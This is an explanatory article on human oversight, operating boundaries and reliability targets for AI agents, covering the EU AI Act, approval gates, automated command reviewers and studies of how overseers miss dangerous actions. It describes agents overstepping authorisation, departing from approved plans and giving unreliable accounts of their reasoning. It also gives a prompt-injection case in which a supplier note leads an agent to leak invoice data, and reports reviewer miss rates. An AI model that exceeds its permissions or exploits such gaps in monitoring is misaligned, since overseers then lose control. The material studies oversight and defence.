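# Human oversight, operating boundaries and reliability requirements for advanced AI systems

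## What the three kinds of requirement are

Human oversight, operating boundaries and reliability targets are safety requirements that developers, regulators and users set for AI systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. An oversight requirement means somebody must watch the system and be able to stop it. An operating boundary defines the tasks, tools, data, places and conditions within which the system may act. A reliability target limits how often it may fail. Aircraft, reactors and weapons have had written requirements of these kinds for decades, and much of the vocabulary for AI comes from those fields. The EU's AI Act contains versions of all three for the systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment delayed many of those obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm summary *EU AI Act Update* (Orrick, 2026).

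### An agent and its hazards

The difficulty is greatest with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. A language model plans its next step and may make a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a calendar, a database or a command line. The program's result goes back into the model's input, and the loop repeats. An agent can therefore delete a file by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake is only a wrong sentence that somebody may or may not act on.

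Suppose an agent runs machine-learning experiments overnight on a cluster of computers that several research teams share. It starts jobs, reads logs, moves data and clears disk space, taking 2,000 actions a night in all. If one action in 10,000 would do serious harm if nothing stopped it, such as deleting another team's results, the expected number of such actions is 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 per night, or one every five nights on average. These numbers are assumptions for illustration, and the figures for a real cluster could be far better or far worse.

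ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. On the cluster, the agent's power to delete other people's files is a hazard and the lost work is the harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, grades severity on four levels, partly by financial loss: $10 million or more is catastrophic, $1 million to $10 million is critical, $100,000 to $1 million is marginal, and anything less is negligible. A hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic regardless of the financial loss.

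Risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place, and there is always some. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry tolerable risk. They also discourage using "safety" as an adjective, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" because the second sounds like a promise that there is no risk.

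### From a feared harm to a requirement

A usable safety requirement names the harm it is meant to prevent, can be tested, and makes a person or office responsible for ensuring that the system meets it. "The agent shall behave responsibly" is worded like a requirement but does none of these things.

Doshi and colleagues show how to turn a worry into such a statement, using the example of a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. The agent can list events, change an event and send email. Their method adapts a form of hazard analysis from aviation and other high-risk fields. The analyst identifies the people the system affects and what they value, turns each value into a possible loss, and asks what behaviour could cause it. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The agent could cause this while doing its job. If the user books a medical appointment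 over a work meeting, the agent could move the meeting and tell the user's colleagues why. The analyst therefore requires that notification emails contain only the essential details of an event, and nothing private without the user's permission.

That requirement is better, but nobody can verify it yet, because the model still has to interpret "private" and "essential". Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite it as a rule about data. An event's details are private from anyone who is not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no call to the email tool may contain data that is private from the recipient. A program that sits between the agent and its tools can check every email against this rule. The rule works only if the data carry correct labels, and the common protocol for connecting agents to tools offers little more than optional hints.

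When a requirement is checked statistically, the pass mark must be set before testing. Otherwise, a developer could look at the failure rate and then declare it good enough. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. It also requires the residual risk of each hazard to be acceptable.

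Ownership is the easiest part to leave out. The Department of Defense standard requires an appropriate authority to accept the known risks before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to them. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, similarly requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

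### One requirement of each kind

ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The three kinds of requirement roughly match these parts. A boundary reduces exposure, since an agent with no access to a file cannot delete it. A reliability target limits how often hazardous events occur. Oversight gives people a chance to limit the harm once something starts to go wrong. The match is not exact, because a boundary can also reduce severity, for example by keeping backups out of reach, but it explains why one kind of requirement is rarely enough.

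The stop control in *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, is a concrete example of an oversight requirement. The people overseeing a high-risk system must, as appropriate, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, meaning one in which they can leave it without further harm. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop halfway through a data transfer could itself destroy data on the cluster. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate work: an organisation has to designate people, train them, and give them both the understanding to notice trouble and the control to act on it.

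The calendar agent's email rule is an operating boundary. On the cluster, an equivalent rule might let the agent write only to its own project's storage.

For reliability, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This target specifies which failures count and over how much use to count them, while "99% accurate" specifies neither. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Its definition of failure covers the process as well as the result, so an agent that finishes its experiments by using a password it had no permission to use has failed.

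### How a weakness in one loads the others

How strict each of these requirements needs to be depends partly on the others. Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, and it requires more oversight as risk and autonomy grow. Rabanser and colleagues argue that if an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, it may be a useful assistant while a person reviews its work but unacceptable once nobody does.

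The Department of Defense standard sets out this trade in a table. It states that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from past records. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has and how much chance there is for something else to intervene. For software that could cause critical harm with no possibility of intervention, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. If independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, engineers no longer have to analyse the code. If another party has to complete each command and redundant safeguards exist, they don't have to analyse the design either. The less chance there is to intervene, the more evidence the standard requires before the software runs. This principle also applies to language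 models, although reading their code would reveal little because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

Tighter boundaries can also make up for inadequate safeguards. The hazard analysis of advanced AI in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a constraint that applies when a model's capabilities or autonomy outgrow its safeguards. Operators must then either upgrade the safeguards or limit what the model may do to what the existing ones can cover. Doshi and colleagues make a similar trade-off, giving up some autonomy and usefulness for firmer guarantees.

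The three kinds of requirement cannot freely replace one another, though. Oversight is the easiest to add on paper, but Gaube and colleagues warn that poor designs create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. If the engineer responsible for the cluster is asleep at three in the morning, requiring human supervision provides almost no protection unless something wakes her in time. Otherwise, protection has to come from the operating boundary and a low failure rate.

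### Why the behaviour is hard to predict

An engineer can often test conventional software once and trust the result, but an AI agent may succeed at a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. They turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the models allowed it, but outcomes still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and server load.

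The measure of outcome consistency takes the share of runs in which a task succeeds, *p*, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low across the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Over 24 months of releases up to mid-2026, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster.

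An average score can hide nearly all of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one configuration five times and got almost the same overall score each time, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But only 15 of the 32 test points passed in every run, while one failed in every run and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The testers had picked a mid-range model because it was inconsistent, so the best agents probably vary on fewer than half of the points. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 50 repeated tasks, results varied on 18% for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. In a larger set of 87 tasks, 24 succeeded at least once in five runs but only 12 succeeded every time, a difference that a single run cannot show.

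An agent may behave inconsistently for reasons other than chance in the computation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates chance from ambiguous instructions, which the agent may interpret differently each time, and from differences in the plan it adopts. Clearer instructions could help with ambiguity but would not reduce rounding errors in the computation.

Testers also cannot list an agent's possible inputs in advance, because it takes instructions in ordinary language and reads whatever its tools return. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when testers made tools fail on purpose, yet many stumbled when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Tools that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. The leak in the calendar example required both reading a calendar and sending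 an email. Doshi and colleagues recommend narrow, task-specific agents largely because it is hard even to write down what must not happen with a wide-scope agent.

Small errors can add up over a long task. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and steps fail independently with nobody correcting them, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Real agents can do better or worse than this. They catch some of their own mistakes, but a false entry in an agent's memory can also cause errors in every later step that relies on it. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a model that presents it as current and a technician who follows it, though no single component appears to have failed. They also cite experiments in which agents delegate work to one another in chains. In some arrangements, breaches of authorisation increased with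 the length of the chain even as more tasks were completed. The evidence on how errors spread is more limited than the evidence on repeated runs, and it supports the claim that errors spread in these ways better than it supports any particular rate.

Finally, the system keeps changing. A new model, a reworded instruction or an updated tool can alter what an agent does, and Pan and colleagues hold that operators must document each such change and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models coped well with renamed fields and altered data formats, though these changes were of medium intensity and cover only some of the shifts that agents face in practice. Replacing the model is a larger change, and higher accuracy in the new one does not guarantee steadier behaviour. If the cluster's operators had measured their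 rate of one harmful action in 10,000 and then switched models, the figure would describe only the agent running the old model.

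## What human overseers do and what the law asks of them

When operators cannot predict a system's behaviour from its past results, they usually assign people to watch it. Under Gaube and colleagues' working definition, these overseers intervene when their professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Their effectiveness under this definition depends on how far they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing them does not by itself make oversight effective.

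### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues distinguish two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system that does it, any people who work with the system, and the organisation's rules for the job. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer, along with their own tools and rules. In a hospital, an AI tool might look for bleeding in head scans while a radiologist uses its results to make a diagnosis. Both belong to the task layer. The oversight layer might include a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the tool's accuracy is slipping. One person can work in both layers. A radiologist who rejects a wrong result is using the tool and overseeing it at the same time.

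Oversight also happens at three levels. Real-time oversight corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, as when the radiologist corrects one patient's report. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs, often over days or weeks, and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. People at each level have to report problems to the others, because a radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can override it each time but cannot retrain the tool. On the shared cluster, the engineer on call would provide real-time oversight, and a team reviewing a month of logs would provide systemic oversight.

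Gaube and colleagues list three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- **Error detection:** a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** a person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally until the two together do better than either would alone.

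Handover might be enough on the cluster if the agent always stopped and asked when unsure. But an agent that confidently deletes the wrong folder won't ask, so someone has to detect the error. Synergy is hardest because a mistaken override can itself do harm.

The same framework includes a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. Its designers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The trials show the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it helps overseers catch more errors.

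### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe an overseer as in, on or out of the loop, but they don't agree on what the phrases mean. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clear test based on what happens if the overseer does nothing. If she is in the loop, the system cannot produce a result without her. If she is on the loop, the system goes ahead by default, but she can prevent, change or override the result. In ordinary usage, out of the loop means that nobody can step in before the system acts.

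An older scale of automation puts the first two positions next to each other. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if a person approves it, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer acts. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the person's role completely. A level 6 system goes ahead even if the person has fallen asleep, while a level 5 system waits for her approval.

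They also distinguish overseers on the loop by when they act. An engineer who watches the cluster agent at midnight can stop a deletion as it happens. If she reads the log at eight the next morning, she can only prevent the next one. She can also act in advance by restricting the agent's access before she goes home. Sometimes that is the only option. A driver cannot correct a car's automatic emergency braking in the moment, but somebody can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes. At the cluster's assumed rate of one serious error every five nights, a morning review would find each error after the files were gone, which helps only if there is a backup.

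*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over the loop", in which a person sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This works well for large volumes of decisions, but the person notices harm to individuals late. The book therefore recommends combining positions according to the stakes, with a person approving individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

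Baum and Laux go further and argue that true oversight always happens on the loop. In their view, someone who must approve every output is part of the process and may click "approve" without exercising any judgement. The dispute is partly about words, since a careful approver does prevent harm and Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both approver and overseer. Their practical point, that the presence of an approver is poor evidence of oversight, is stronger.

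Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many read it as requiring human involvement somewhere in the process. A formal signature may not satisfy this older law either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to a ruling on credit scores in which the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even where an official had the power to decide otherwise.

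### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. All four are matters of degree, and the paper does not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. Time is not a separate condition, but the paper treats time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and power.

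An overseer who does not understand what the system is doing cannot tell a fault from normal operation. The engineer might see the cluster agent delete a folder but not know whether it held temporary files or another team's results. Gaube and colleagues break understanding into three steps: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. The first step fails if a log omits the folder's owner, and the second fails if an alert is buried among hundreds of others. Explanations generated by the system do not guarantee that the overseer understands or intervenes well. People who leave a task to AI also get less practice at it, and over time they may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

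An overseer without the power to intervene can only watch. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The result concerns how participants felt and does not show that they performed worse, but it fits Sterz and colleagues' argument that moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control. If they are right, organisations are wrong to blame powerless overseers for accidents.

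Overseers can run short of time even in an ordinary office task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Too little activity is also a problem. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The cluster engineer would be in a similar position, with about 10,000 actions to watch for each seriously harmful one.

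Overseers lose motivation when they cannot see that their work makes a difference. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant served 159 students, and each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and doubted that their feedback had any effect. They had some reason for doubt, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality first and used it only once to update the assistant. Late in the study, the researchers gave the tutors a filter for choosing conversations, which made the work more interesting, and a way to share comments with each other, which they valued. They still doubted that their feedback had any effect. The sample was small and came from one course, and the study examined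 the tutors' experience rather than the errors they caught. Still, a better interface is unlikely to reassure overseers whose corrections are not used.

Rules meant to make overseers careful can also weaken their motivation to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if overseers must file a report every time they override a system, they may let a doubtful output stand. Conflicting duties can have a similar effect. A personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings may hesitate to invite people whom the system ranked low.

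### How developers oversee software agents

Most research on oversight consists of theory or short laboratory tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead examines daily practice, through interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Sixteen used agents several times a week or more, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience, so the group should be better at overseeing agents than most users.

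The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight work.

| Kind of work | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, set permissions and listed things the agent must never delete | Agents sometimes ignored instructions, and developers knew little about how they worked |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test | It was hard to judge how much detail the agent needed |
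| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at logs and watched for unusually long runs | Agents gave unreliable accounts of their reasoning, and correcting them midway often failed |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | Code written by an agent took longer to understand, and every fix called for another review |

Half of this oversight work takes place before the agent starts, whereas earlier research mostly describes oversight as watching and checking. Some developers spent a long time configuring their agents, while others used the default settings. Developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly. That explanation would not apply to an agent that runs all night.

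Reviewing code after it is written also offers more protection than reviewing the cluster agent's log would. New code generally has no effect on a product until a developer adds it, so a reviewer can still reject it, whereas an agent's file deletions take effect immediately.

Agents produced more code than developers could comfortably read, and many developers relied on rules of thumb. One was that a good plan means good work. This saves a lot of reading but fails when the agent departs from the plan, which participants had seen happen. Another was that code is correct if it passes its tests. One participant argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee the tests. That would be hard to do, especially since agents sometimes wrote the tests too.

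Developers also assumed that a quick skim would reveal any serious problem, and that it was reasonable to trust the agent in areas they did not know well. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Another gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake.

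Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One participant still read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others relaxed their checks for prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. The interviews record only what developers said they did, so they cannot show how many errors went unnoticed because of the shortcuts.

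### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets the oversight requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Whether the Act covers an AI company's own research agents is a separate question. An amendment published in July 2026 delayed the high-risk obligations. According to the law firm Cooley, the new deadline for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. That deadline moved mainly because the technical standards companies would use to demonstrate compliance were not ready. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment also removed AI in machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules and left it to the EU's separate machinery law.

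Paragraph 4, in the European Commission's text, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
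5. intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

The first three abilities concern understanding and the last two concern power, but none concerns time or motivation. Article 26 may partly fill this gap, since it also requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary support". However, it does not define that support, so a deployer could argue that a manual is enough even if an overseer would ask for a lighter workload.

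Paragraph 3 divides the practical measures between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer. The provider must identify suitable measures before the system goes on sale. It can build them in where that is technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider would normally supply a stop button, and the deployer would decide who staffs it and for how long.

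This division is poorly suited to automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that many of its causes lie with the deployer, including fatigue, workload and training. They argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to address the causes they control. The article's wording allows this reading but does not explicitly impose the duty.

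Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who simply trusts the first adds little. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

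The two-person rule is also hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's claim that oversight always happens on the loop. The Act counts the rule among its oversight measures, yet no one can act on a match until both checkers confirm it.

### Testing for compliance

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an auditor could test compliance with Article 14 by checklist or by experiment. An auditor using a checklist would typically confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been adequately trained and told about automation bias. This method is familiar and takes little effort, but a system could pass every item even if its overseer was not monitoring it.

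In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right decisions. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise in studying people. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after the system or the staff change. Serious errors are also rare. At the rate assumed for the cluster, researchers would have to wait about 100 nights to see 20 of them. They would probably have to stage harmless errors instead, but overseers who see an error every hour may stay more alert than those who see one or two a week.

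Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. This seems sensible when equipment is missing, because an auditor who finds no stop button hardly needs an experiment. A checklist with every box ticked is harder to interpret, because it can seem to give a clear answer while showing only that the conditions for oversight exist on paper. For systems that could do serious harm, there is a good case for running the experiment even then.

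Both methods need a standard for the right decision, and sometimes there isn't one. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as unfair if one group's rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair under the provider's rule. An overseer might reasonably object that the difference is a single candidate. EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics and more on context, so an auditor could not simply mark her decision as wrong.

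Automation bias is especially hard to test for. One mistaken approval is weak evidence of it, because anyone can make a mistake, and recreating the work as an experiment after an accident would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and check the timestamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Providers may treat the awareness requirement as a duty to notify, and simply add a warning to the manual. Psychologists understand the bias mainly as a problem of attention, and a warning does not reduce an overseer's fatigue or caseload. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer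 for their decisions. This evidence does not prove that warnings are useless, but it gives reason to change working conditions as well. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law already points that way, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not meet that requirement.

A provider could also make overseers too distrustful. If a system constantly expresses doubt about its own output, overseers may reject good results, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person, and Article 14 does not mention that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Such a clause would require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep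 up with new findings about what helps overseers.

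## Approving actions before they happen

An approval gate holds an agent's riskier actions until a person or an automated reviewer allows them. It can prevent harm that a log would only record, but it gives no protection if the reviewer allows everything. Many people who use agents have to answer the same approval question many times a day, and a warning about automation bias is unlikely to help them. In an experiment that the AI developer Anthropic published in August 2026, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The company has since made an automated reviewer the default in its coding agent.

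### One action's path through a gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the gate in Claude Code. Suppose the cluster agent has a gate of the same design. The agent finds the disk nearly full and decides to delete a folder of old results.

1. The agent issues the deletion command, and the gate holds it.
2. Fixed rules apply first. A deny rule blocks a command outright, and an allow rule lets it run. Tools that only read files need no review, and neither do edits to files inside the agent's own project. No rule covers this deletion, so it goes to the automated reviewer.
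3. A language model gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the command. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the model looks at the command again, this time reasoning step by step about what it would do and whether the user authorised it.
5. If the model approves, the command runs. If not, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way of doing the job.
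6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

The second check exists to avoid needless interruptions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions that the gate missed, from 6.6% to 17% in a separate set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

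The reviewing model reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because files and web pages may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4812, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

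The gate also needs a reliable record. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a program outside the agent's control should record each command and its effects, without relying on the agent's own account. The design also ties each approval to the exact command the reviewer saw, and checks again if the details change. Otherwise the agent could delete a different folder from the one the engineer approved.

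OpenAI requires approval when its coding agent, Codex, tries to act outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach or change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. The agent then found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

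At the same rates, the cluster agent's 2,000 actions a night would produce 144 requests and one or two denials, and the engineer would get a question roughly every other night. If she had to answer every request herself, the agent would wake her 144 times a night. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The automated reviewer answers requests that a person would otherwise answer, and the sandbox's limits do not change.

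### Every action, risky actions or whole plans

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared asking the user about every action with two alternative policies in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

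The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time per person |
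|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model screens, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person writes standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules did worst because people mostly avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. The comparison is limited because Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment, and the difference from the screening group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some approvals were also probably sincere. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind.

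More worryingly, people in the screening group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, even though the model had flagged every one. A gate that sends only risky actions to a person saves time, but it still depends on that person to reject the ones that overreach.

A user can also approve a whole plan and let the agent carry out the steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as one way to interrupt people less. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often does not. However, the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had seen agents depart from approved plans. A plan may also lack some details when the user approves it. For example, the cluster agent cannot list the folders it will delete until it has looked at the disk.

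Approving single steps fails in a different way, as an example from Hossain and colleagues shows. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the agent may use the tool, and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. She would need to know where the file's contents came from, and that information is in neither the request nor the original plan.

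Many users switch approval prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that allowed some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

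### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's article also reports an experiment on how well people review commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

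Testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. It allowed six that testers stopped.

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate did not change with the length of the session.

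Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful person would also approve. The rejection rate suggests that users read the agent's proposals and disagree with some of them when the decision seems worth their time. It has little to do with safety, though, since people may reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.

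Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

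The artificial setting could have biased the experiment in either direction. Testers had less reason to stop a destructive command than a developer whose own database was at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were easier to recognise than many real mistakes. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline over a session, because testers who approve quickly could also get through more prompts and so account for more of the late ones. Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands that the automated reviewer blocked in these sessions, so there is no false-positive rate to compare with the 89%.

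Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the article, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automated reviewer, and he would like more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Even so, the gap is 75 percentage points, so developers at work could catch several times 13.6% of dangerous commands and still fall well short of the automated reviewer.

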